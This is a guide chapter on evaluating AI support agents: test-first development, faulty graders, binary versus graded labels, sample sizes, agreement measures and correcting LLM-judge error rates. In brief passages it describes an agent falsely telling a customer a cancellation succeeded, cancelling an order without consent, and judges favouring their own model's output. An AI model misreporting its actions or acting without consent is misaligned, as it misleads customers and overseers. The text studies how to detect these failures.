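Some software developers write tests before the code that has to pass them. The same practice for AI products is called eval-driven development, and practitioners disagree about whether to use it. Husain and Shankar's answer in *AI Evals* is "Generally no." They argue that a language model can fail in so many ways that a team will guess wrongly about which failures matter and waste effort measuring things that don't affect users. They recommend starting with error analysis, then writing evaluators for the failures it finds.

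Anthropic instead recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then working until the agent passes. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases, and writing a test forces them to settle the question. Anthropic also builds features in anticipation of better models. When a new model arrives, it runs the capability suite to see which of these features now work.

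Husain and Shankar are closer to Anthropic in practice than this suggests. They make an exception for rules where success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. Anthropic wants the first tasks to come from real failures and from checks the team already does by hand.

The shop could write its consent check before building the agent, because it knows the rule and can test it easily. It could also specify what the database should look like after a cancellation. But the shop probably wouldn't have predicted that the agent would read a tool's result correctly and then quote the wrong refund, as happened in five of the 200 traces reviewed earlier. For failures like that, Husain and Shankar's advice is better, especially if the evaluator is a judge, which they say needs more than 100 labelled examples.

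Both recommendations are based on experience with products, not on a comparison of teams that did and did not write tests first. Teams can still start late. Anthropic says that Bolt, whose agent builds apps, already had many users when it began building evaluations, and had a working evaluation system within three months.

### When the test is wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then examined the tasks and found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness.

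Most of that gain came from the harness. Princeton University's results pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, list the model at 42.22% with the benchmark's original harness and 77.78% with Claude Code. The change of harness accounts for about 36 of the 53 points. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes the further improvement to manual corrections of grading errors and now lists the benchmark as solved.

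Faulty grading can also reward the wrong behaviour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found several tasks that told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

A fault in the harness can produce an improvement that isn't real. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case described by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. A new model seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Buleandra was about to share the result with Anthropic's research team, but first he read the traces and saw that the new model often added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This reasonable habit happened to avoid a defect in the harness that affected the older model.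 When Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

The shop could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose its database check required every record except order 1041 to stay the same, but the system also updated the time of the customer's last visit. Every trial would fail, however well the agent behaved. Anthropic says that when a capable model fails a task in all of many attempts, the problem is usually in the task. Running the reference solution would reveal the mistake immediately. A less regular fault, like the one Buleandra found, may show up only when someone compares the traces behind a change in the score.

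## Pass or fail labels compared with graded scores

Before grading failures that code can't reliably detect, a team has to choose between pass-or-fail labels and scores on a scale such as 1 to 5. The choice affects how quickly reviewers work, how often they agree, and how many traces they must read to tell two versions of the agent apart.

### The case for pass or fail

*AI Evals* recommends binary labels, mainly because they make reviewers decide. On a five-point scale, a reviewer who isn't sure can give a 3. Reviewers also disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and may argue over it when either score would lead to the same fix. Husain and Shankar find binary labels quicker to give, although they cite no timings.

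Instacart, the US grocery delivery company, came to a similar view while evaluating its support chatbot. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu describes a system in which a model marks each conversation true or false on criteria grouped under five headings, such as answer correctness and compliance. In Instacart's experiments, binary scoring was more consistent than finer scales such as 1 to 10, matched human judgement better, and needed less work on the prompts.

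Wu gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The post reports near-perfect accuracy on simple criteria such as politeness, and over 90% on those that require knowledge of Instacart's business, but these figures are for one way of prompting the judge. Subjective criteria remained difficult with binary labels. People disagreed about whether an answer was concise, and models tended to be stricter than people. Instacart kept the conciseness check only as a rough warning of large changes.

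### The case for partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity, but fails to process the refund. Anthropic considers this meaningfully better than failing immediately, and wants the score to show the difference. Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) lists binary success rates among the older measures that fall short for chatbots built on LLMs.

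Partial credit is most useful when an agent rarely finishes a task. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* reports a pass rate for coding agents tested on 30 tasks, along with a completion rate that measures how close each run came to a full solution. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 28.0% and a completion rate of 82.2%. An engineer who saw only the pass rate might assume that most runs had gone badly wrong.

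A nearly complete result may be of little use to the person who receives it. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) give the example of a report for a company takeover that finds eight of ten legal risks. They argue that this report is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes. Similarly, in the kettle conversation, knowing that the agent found the right order would help the shop's engineers, but the customer still receives a kettle she tried to cancel.

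### Many small checks and the pass-all rate

A common compromise is to split one broad judgement into many binary checks. *AI Evals* suggests checking for each expected fact and reporting, say, that four out of five were present, instead of rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Each label is still a pass or a fail, but the total can show gradual progress. Scale AI gives each binary criterion a weight and adds the weighted results into a score between 0 and 1, which it uses to rank proposed code changes.

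A total score depends heavily on how the checks are weighted. The kettle trace passed three of the shop's six code checks, and would have passed five if the cancellation tool had succeeded. But an agent that cancelled the right order without asking would also pass five. An unweighted total would count a cancellation without consent the same as a premature message that turned out to be true. Weights could fix this, but Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weights. If a combined score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, nobody can tell from the number what improved for users.

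They prefer a pass-all rate, in which an example passes only if it passes every check. The team still needs the separate results to see which checks are failing. Suppose each of five checks passes 95% of examples. The pass-all rate is 95% if the same examples fail every check, 75% if no example fails more than one, and about 77% (0.95^5) if the failures are independent. Adding a check can lower the rate but never raise it, so rates are comparable only when the checks stay the same.

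The pass-all rate can be very low when tasks have many criteria, even if the agent meets most of them. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has a benchmark that counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion. In one task, an agent has to find contract clauses that a takeover would trigger, and its report must satisfy 57 criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives results from a separate implementation of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 93.6% of the criteria but only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks, so the pass-all rate couldn't distinguish between them.

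The same rate can magnify small differences between stronger models. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.1% of the criteria and 7.5% of the tasks. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 2.5 percentage points on the criteria, but Fable 5 passed almost twice as many tasks. Grading errors also matter more, because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole task. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria at random, it would reject about 44% of perfect reports on the 57-criterion task (1 − 0.99^57).

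*AI Evals* suggests reporting separate pass-all rates for failures that should block a release and for those the team can tolerate. The shop might put consent and false confirmations in the first group, and tone in the second. This still requires criteria that don't overlap much. Wu found that models sometimes marked a conversation as failing several related criteria when it had really failed only one.

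### Whether graded scores need larger samples

*AI Evals* also argues that graded scales need larger samples to detect a difference. A rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, makes it possible to test this claim:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here, n is the number of traces needed in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is the difference the team wants to detect. The rule assumes 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference of that size) and a 5% significance level (the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference). The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power.

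Suppose the shop's current agent passes 70% of traces and a new version passes 75%. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At the midpoint of 72.5%, this gives:

n ≈ 16 × 0.725 × 0.275 / 0.05² ≈ 1,280 traces per group

Larger changes need far fewer traces. A rise from 70% to 80% would take about 300 per group.

Now suppose each trace has an underlying quality that follows a normal distribution, and reviewers can measure it perfectly. A trace passes if its quality is above a fixed line. For 70% of traces to pass, the average must be 0.524 standard deviations above the line. For 75%, it must be 0.674. The new version has therefore raised the average by 0.150 standard deviations:

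n ≈ 16 × 1² / 0.150² ≈ 710 traces per group

In this ideal case, the claim in *AI Evals* is wrong. Pass-or-fail labels require about 80% more traces than graded scores because they don't record how far each trace is from the line between passing and failing.

Real graded scores also vary because raters differ from one another and the same rater can score differently from one day to the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between traces. Rater noise widens the spread of scores without widening the gap between the two versions, so the required sample becomes 710 traces divided by the reliability. At a reliability of about 0.56, graded scores need 1,280 traces, the same as error-free pass-or-fail labels.

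Pass-or-fail labels contain errors too. If reviewers mislabel 10% of good traces and 10% of bad ones, true pass rates of 70% and 75% will appear as 66% and 70%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 2,180 traces per group. Graded scores would then need fewer traces if their reliability was above about 0.33.

Some human ratings suggest that reliability can fall on either side of the first threshold. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks. On a 0–5 scale, the reliability of the group's average score was 0.957. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of a single rater, implies about 0.65 for one student. On the benchmark of open-ended answers, the group's reliability was 0.899, which implies about 0.43 for one student.

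By the calculation above, one student's scores would require roughly 1,100 traces per group in the first case and 1,700 in the second. So a single reviewer's grades may require more or fewer traces than error-free binary labels, depending on the task. These figures are only illustrations, since the students weren't grading agent traces and the second figure is based on 25 items.

The calculation also assumes that the new version improves every trace by the same amount, but fixes to agents often affect only a small share of traces. Early confirmations appeared in 14 of the 200 cancellation traces reviewed earlier, or 7%. If a change reduced them to 1%, a binary check for that failure could detect the improvement with about 170 traces per group. A general quality score might hardly change, because the other 93% of traces would stay the same. This is a stronger argument for specific binary checks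 than the general claim about sample sizes.

In practice, the hardest part is guessing σ and δ. *Sample size calculations* applies the same rule to a blood-pressure treatment, using estimates from studies in a single systematic review. The required sample size ranged from 75 to 4,624 patients per group, depending on which estimates a researcher chose.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Since so much depends on rater noise, a team with several reviewers should measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who pass most traces will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

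κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In an invented example, two reviewers at the shop independently label 100 traces for whether the agent made clear which order it was about to cancel.

| | Reviewer B: pass | Reviewer B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
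| Reviewer A: fail | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 85 traces. Reviewer A passes 80% and reviewer B passes 75%, so by chance they would both pass 60% (0.80 × 0.75) and both fail 5% (0.20 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 65%:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

If reviewer B had passed every trace without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 80 traces, but κ would be 0.

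Published κ values for binary criteria are often somewhat higher than the shop's 0.57. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, two people independently made 852 judgements and agreed on 89.6% of them, with a κ of 0.75. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's labels with those of human annotators on 664 items. The labels matched on 89.3% of the items, with a κ of 0.76. The widely used Landis–Koch scale classes 0.76 as "substantial" agreement and 0.57 as "moderate".

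These names are only conventions, and κ also depends on how common failures are. Suppose each reviewer failed seven traces out of 100, but only two were the same. They would agree on 90% of the traces, yet κ would be about 0.23. The low value is a useful warning, because the reviewers disagreed about ten of the twelve traces that either of them failed.

For graded scores, ordinary κ counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5, so researchers often use a weighted version that penalises large gaps more than small ones. Comparing a weighted κ for a five-point scale with an ordinary κ for pass or fail therefore can't show which format is better.

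### Experiments with binary and graded scoring

The largest reported benefit of binary scoring is in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Nine experts graded 303 reports written by research agents, and the paper compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. The measure of agreement was macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when the options were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", but 0.53–0.57 when "partially satisfied" was also an option.

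The way the comparison was set up favours binary scoring. Sharma and colleagues produced the binary labels by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which removed any disagreement between those two verdicts. Guessing also gives a higher F1 with two categories than with three. The result suggests that graders often disagreed about partial success, but doesn't show that they would judge more accurately if asked for a pass or fail. The three research agents ranked in the same order under both schemes.

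Adding a third category to pass/fail labels doesn't always reduce agreement much. In *SLR-Eval*, models made nine judgements of each of 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion. Two judgements of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time on whether the response satisfied the criterion. When the models also had to distinguish missing the criterion from contradicting it, agreement fell only to 92.3%. A contradiction is probably easier to define than "partially satisfied", so the meaning of each category may matter more than the number of categories.

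Finer scales can still be useful when an approximate grade is enough. *Autorubric* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four graded criteria. The model gave the right grade 44% of the time, but came within one step 87% of the time. It also tended to avoid the middle of the scale, while Husain and Shankar describe the opposite habit in people. The model was more accurate on factual criteria, but these covered different questions, and *Autorubric* warns that its data do not support binary criteria as a universal default.

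Switching from pass or fail labels to graded scores may also change whether a grader is too generous or too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that Jev, a commercial classifier, was too generous on two sets of binary criteria and too harsh on most graded ones. But the subject matter and the source of the human labels also differed between the binary and graded criteria, so the scale may not be the cause.

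Graded scores work best when the thing being measured is a matter of degree. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compares scoring each text directly with calculating scores from people's choices between pairs of texts. On one dataset, a model's direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the scores from pairs, compared with 0.85 for experts' direct scores.

If a team chooses graded scores, the range makes some difference. Li and colleagues compared the average scores of six models with the human average and found the closest match on a 0–5 scale, where agreement was 0.853 out of a possible 1. Agreement was 0.840 on a 0–100 scale and 0.805 on a 0–10 scale. On open-ended answers, though, agreement on the 0–5 scale was only 0.517, slightly lower than on the 0–10 scale. They didn't test pass or fail labels.

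Noisy grades may be good enough for comparing versions but too unreliable for judging a single trace. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated 300 samples of model behaviour for traits such as boldness and deference. Agreement on single samples ranged from 0.12 to 0.51 but improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

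None of these experiments had the same people grade the same agent traces in both formats. A team could run this comparison itself by having two reviewers label 100 traces as pass or fail and then, some weeks later, score the same traces from 1 to 5.

### One expert or several reviewers

Husain and Shankar advise relying on one expert, with exceptions such as large companies and companies that serve several cultures. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A company with only one reviewer can't know whether its tasks meet that standard, and its labels may be consistent but still reflect one person's unusual opinion. To check, the company could have its expert label every trace and a colleague label a sample of them without seeing the expert's verdicts.

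When reviewers disagree, Husain and Shankar suggest asking which part of the reviewers' instructions caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next case. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I cancel your order from Monday?" One reviewer passes it because the customer placed only one order that day, but another fails it because the agent didn't say the order was for a kettle. The shop could decide that the agent must always name the item, add this example to the reviewers' instructions, and relabel the affected traces. If the reviewers still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason.

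Short examples seem to improve agreement between judges and experts, but longer instructions can reduce it. When Sharma and colleagues added examples to their criteria, agreement rose by 0.01–0.03 on the binary scale. It fell by about 0.2 when they had a model expand the criteria instead.

Husain and Shankar advise against outsourcing the labelling to another company, because its staff don't know the product or its users. They make an exception for mechanical tasks, such as checking whether an email address is valid. Hiring outside experts is different from outsourcing all the labelling. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical content.

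### How standards change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and her colleagues, introduced the term "criteria drift" for reviewers' tendency to revise their standards as they read. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) recounts that several evaluation tools require people to specify their criteria in advance, whereas Shankar's team built EvalGen, which proposes criteria based on the user's analysis of outputs.

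In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants also revised and expanded the criteria they had set before seeing any outputs. Models that wrote criteria changed them too. The paper raises the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. For instance, a reviewer who has just read five long-winded replies might add a rule about brevity that matters little for most other replies. Testing new criteria on unread traces would help distinguish the two.

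Drift in standards is harder to manage on a graded scale. *Who's Keeping Score?* points out that a scoring system needs rules that separate each score from the others and together cover every case. A pass-or-fail label has one boundary to define, while a five-point scale has four, and any of them could move when standards change.

Changes in a reviewer's standards can also distort comparisons over time. If the shop's reviewer becomes stricter in March, the April version of the agent may appear worse than the February version even if the agent's performance hasn't changed. To avoid this, the reviewer can label traces from both versions in one sitting, in random order and without knowing which version produced each trace.

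## Using a model as a grader and measuring its errors

Teams often use a language model as a judge to detect failures that code can't reliably recognise, such as the invented shop's false confirmations. The judge reads part of a trace and returns a verdict. Judges also make mistakes, and a team that doesn't measure those mistakes can get the failure rate badly wrong.

### Building a judge for one failure mode

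According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure mode. It is easier to get a judge to agree with people on a narrow question, such as "Did the agent hand the customer to a colleague when it had to?", than on a broad one, such as "Was this a good conversation?" A failure on a narrow question also gives the team something specific to fix. Husain and Shankar advise against ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence, except to find traces to read.

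Suppose the shop wants a judge for false confirmations. The definition in its prompt might read:

The grader returns "fail" if the agent told the customer that it had cancelled an order, no cancellation of that order succeeded, and the agent did not correct itself. It returns "pass" if the agent made no such claim, the cancellation succeeded, or the agent corrected itself. It returns "unknown" if the record does not show whether the cancellation succeeded.

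The kettle trace fails under this definition. If the tool had succeeded, the trace would pass even though the agent spoke too soon, because a code check already covers the order of events. The prompt should also include a few labelled examples, especially borderline ones such as "I'll cancel that for you now" (a promise) and "That's all sorted" (a confirmation).

The judge can answer "unknown" instead of guessing when the log is incomplete, and a person can read those traces instead. The shop shouldn't just drop these traces from its figures, because a timeout in the order system could cause both a gap in the log and a false confirmation.

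*AI Evals* advises giving a judge only the parts of the trace it needs, since extra material can make its verdicts worse. This judge needs the agent's messages to the customer and the cancellation calls with their results, but probably not the product searches. The team can test whether a piece of context helps by removing it and checking whether the judge agrees with human labels more or less often.

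Cutting too much of a trace can remove the evidence a judge needs to detect a fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk, inserted faults into correct runs and tested whether a fairly small model could find them. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged 34–76% of these runs, depending on the fault. But it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, because the text it read was the same. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

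*AI Evals* suggests developing the grader's prompt with a powerful model, then trying cheaper models and measuring how much accuracy drops.

### Training, development and test sets

The team measures the judge model's errors by comparing its verdicts with an expert's labels. *AI Evals* recommends 100–200 labelled traces for each failure mode, divided into three sets.

| Set | Share of labels | Use |
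|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Comparing verdicts with labels while revising the prompt |
| Test | 40–45% | One final check after all changes |

The development and test sets should each contain 30–50 failures and 30–50 good traces where possible. When the judge and the expert disagree, the cause may be a vague definition, missing context or a wrong label. Husain and Shankar recommend reading some of these disagreements before using software to tune the prompt, because rewording a prompt can't supply a missing tool result.

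Repeatedly tuning a judge's prompt on the development set inflates its score there. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which would catch 80% of failures in the long run, on a development set containing 40 failures. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to catch about 91% on average, just by luck. Real prompts tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The test set avoids this problem only if nobody uses its results to make further changes. If the judge does much worse on the test set and the team revises the prompt, the next final check needs new examples.

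Finding enough failures can be hard. If 2% of conversations contain a false confirmation, the shop would have to read about 2,000 random traces to find 40. It can search for likely cases instead, but the ones it finds may be unusually obvious, which would make the judge look better than it is. It can also deliberately damage correct traces, as Mohammadi did. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses nine kinds of damage to test judges that compare two traces. Damaging traces deliberately makes the labels certain, but the artificial faults may not resemble the agent's own.

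The team also has to decide what the expert sees. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 agent runs using the same information as the judge, but without seeing its verdicts. This is a fair test of the judge's reasoning, but it can't show whether the judge lacked important information. To check that, the shop's expert would need to see the whole trace and the final state of the order.

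### Why an accurate judge can report the wrong failure rate

*AI Evals* recommends two measures of a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good traces that it passes. "Positive" here means that a failure is present.

In an invented example, the shop's judge has a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%. It grades 1,000 traces, 20 of which contain a false confirmation.

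| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good traces | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of traces as failures, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 16 of its 65 flags are correct, a precision of about 25%. Most of the flags are wrong because good traces outnumber failures 49 to 1, even though the judge wrongly flags only 5% of good traces.

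Overall agreement hides the problem. This judge agrees with the expert on 947 traces, or 94.7%, but a judge that answered "pass" every time would agree on 98% and catch no failures. *AgentLTL* (2026) had a similar result when it compared a judge with an automatic check of whether agents' answers were grounded in their tools' output. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge counted 6.4% of answers as grounded and the automatic check 20.9%, and two graders with those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

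The shop can avoid many false alarms by first using code to find the conversations in which a cancellation didn't succeed, since only those can contain a false confirmation. If there were 60 of them, including all 20 failures, a judge with the same TPR and TNR would raise about 2 false alarms instead of 49, and its precision would be 89%. The shop would have to measure the TNR again, though, because these conversations are harder to judge. Something went wrong in each one, and the judge has to recognise when the agent was honest about it.

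### Correcting the failure rate

If the team knows the TPR and TNR, it can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. Flags come from real failures that the judge catches and good traces that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate + TNR − 1 = true rate × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Therefore:

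true rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models and added confidence intervals. They count a correct response as "positive", so what they call sensitivity is the TNR here.

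Lee and colleagues also show that the direction of the error depends on how common failures are. The shop's judge overstates the failure rate when fewer than 20% of traces fail and understates it when more do. At 20%, missed failures and false alarms cancel out. If a team reduced failures from 40% to 5%, the judge's raw figure would fall only from 35% to 8.75%.

The correction estimates how many failures there are, but doesn't identify them. The shop would still have 65 flagged traces, 49 of them good.

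### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

So far the example has treated the TPR and TNR as known, but in practice they come from a small number of labels. Suppose the shop's test set had 40 failures, of which the judge caught 32, and 40 good traces, of which it passed 38. These results give the same 80% and 95%. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[f(1 − f)/n + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/a + (1 − r)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/b] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

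Here, f is the flagged rate, r is the corrected rate, n is the number of traces the judge graded, a is the number of labelled failures, and b is the number of labelled good traces. For the shop, about 95% of the variance comes from the term containing the TNR. One more or one fewer false alarm among the 40 good traces would change the estimated TNR by 2.5 points and the corrected rate by more than 3 points.

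By the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, the true failure rate could be from 0% to about 9%, a range that includes the uncorrected 6.5%. Labelling more good traces would narrow this range, while grading more traces with the judge would barely change it. By their approximate rule, the shop should label about seven good traces for every failure if its only aim is to estimate the overall rate. The balanced test set in *AI Evals* is better for checking that the judge catches failures.

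The shop might estimate its failure rate just as well without a judge. If the expert labelled 80 random traces and found two failures, a standard 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 0.3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels on random traces. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% even when half of all traces fail. At a 2% failure rate, by their formula, both must be above about 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though stronger models came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

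A judge can still help people find rare failures by flagging traces for them to read. They would find 16 failures in 65 flagged traces, compared with 2 in 100 random ones.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, measures how much more often the judge flags failures than good traces. If the judge flags traces at random, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more the formula magnifies errors in the flagged rate. With the shop's denominator of 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.3 points. With a denominator of 0.1, the same error would shift the corrected rate by 10 points.

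Some judges flag faulty runs only slightly more often than correct ones. When Mohammadi's judge saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 45% of the runs whose faults left the final outcome intact, 4.8 percentage points more than its rate for the matching correct runs. A correction based on that difference would multiply errors by about 21.

The formula can also give a negative rate. If the shop's judge flagged 4% of traces, the corrected rate would be −1.3%, because the judge is expected to flag 5% by mistake even when there are no failures. Teams normally report a negative rate as zero, but it may mean the TNR has changed.

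The correction still works if the failure rate changes, but not if the judge's accuracy changes. If a faulty software update raised false confirmations from 2% to 10%, the judge would flag 12.5% of traces, and the formula would correctly return 10%. But if a new version of the agent wrote vaguer messages and the judge's TNR fell to 92%, the judge would flag 9.4% of traces. Using the old TNR, the shop would calculate a failure rate of 5.9%, although the true rate was still 2%.

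This is a serious risk when a team compares two versions of an agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judges to grade two small models' answers to multiple-choice benchmark questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator for biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same judge accuracy figures for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations, correcting with shared figures sometimes produced a larger error than not correcting.

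Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on a corrected comparison. For the shop, this means labelling some traces from each new version of the agent, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts in a different way. The team takes the judge's failure rate on all the traces and adjusts it by the average difference between the human and judge labels on a random sample:

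true rate ≈ judge's rate on all traces + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6.8% of the shop's 10,000 conversations. The expert labels a random sample of 200 from the 10,000 and finds four failures (2%), while the judge flags 13 of the same 200 (6.5%). The estimated failure rate is 6.8% + (2% − 6.5%) = 2.3%.

This simple version can be worse than ignoring the judge. With 200 human labels and the shop's rates, the margin of error is roughly ±1.9 points from the human labels alone, but ±3.1 points with the formula above. The judge's many false alarms add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

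true rate ≈ human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all traces − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

A λ of 1 gives the simple version, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. The team chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.24 in this example. The margin then falls to about ±1.8 points, so the judge helps only slightly. It would help much more if the failure were common. If 20% of traces failed, the shop could use the same judge to reach a given precision with about 44% of the human labels it would otherwise need.

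In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. But PPI++ needs human labels from the same traffic as the traces being evaluated. If the failure rate rose to 10% and the shop reused its old labels in the simple version, it would get 12.5% − 4.5% = 8%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate here, as long as the TPR and TNR stay the same. So PPI++ suits a team that can label a fresh random sample each time, and Rogan–Gladen is the better fit when the labels are fixed and the failure rate changes.

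### Measurements on agent traces

People don't always agree about agent traces, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones and marked each run as a success or failure. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

Some judges come reasonably close to people on similar tasks. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a judge with four annotators on 128 phone-agent runs and found a kappa of at least 0.64 with each annotator. The annotators passed 36–50% of the runs they graded, so failures were common and agreement was more informative than it would be for the shop's rare false confirmations.

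But agreement alone doesn't show which failures a judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle real transactions, makes this criticism of much earlier research on judges. *BabelJudge* names some weaknesses to test for in traces. A judge may prefer the longer of two runs even if the extra steps add nothing, or it may overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value passed to a real one. At the shop, a judge could miss such a wrong value when the agent cancels order 1052 instead of 1041. Code can check the order number, so this doesn't need a judge.

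### Bias towards a model's own work

A judge may also favour output from the model it runs on. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies did not separate deserved high ratings from bias.

One way to tell whether a model judge favours its own answers or those answers are actually better is to compare its ratings with other judges' ratings of the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew with the length of the output on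 medical and programming tasks. Agent traces are often long, but neither paper tested them.

Results on agents are less worrying. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for tool calls with scores calculated by a program. On average, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the range of its errors for four other models. The exception was grading whether tool calls were in the right sequence, where it overrated itself by 0.172 and any other model by at most 0.008. In *iOSWorld*, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more than a judge from the agent's own model family did, but the comparison covered only 32 runs.

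*AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model for the agent and the judge if the judge has a high TPR and TNR on the test set. This is reasonable for a team tracking one agent. A team choosing between an agent built on the judge's own model and one built on a rival's should measure both rates separately for each agent, because a bias towards one of them could otherwise look like a real difference in quality.

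### A harder test of judgement

Judges are less reliable when nobody can state the criteria precisely. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The models didn't grade agent traces, so their scores don't measure how often a judge would recognise a false confirmation.

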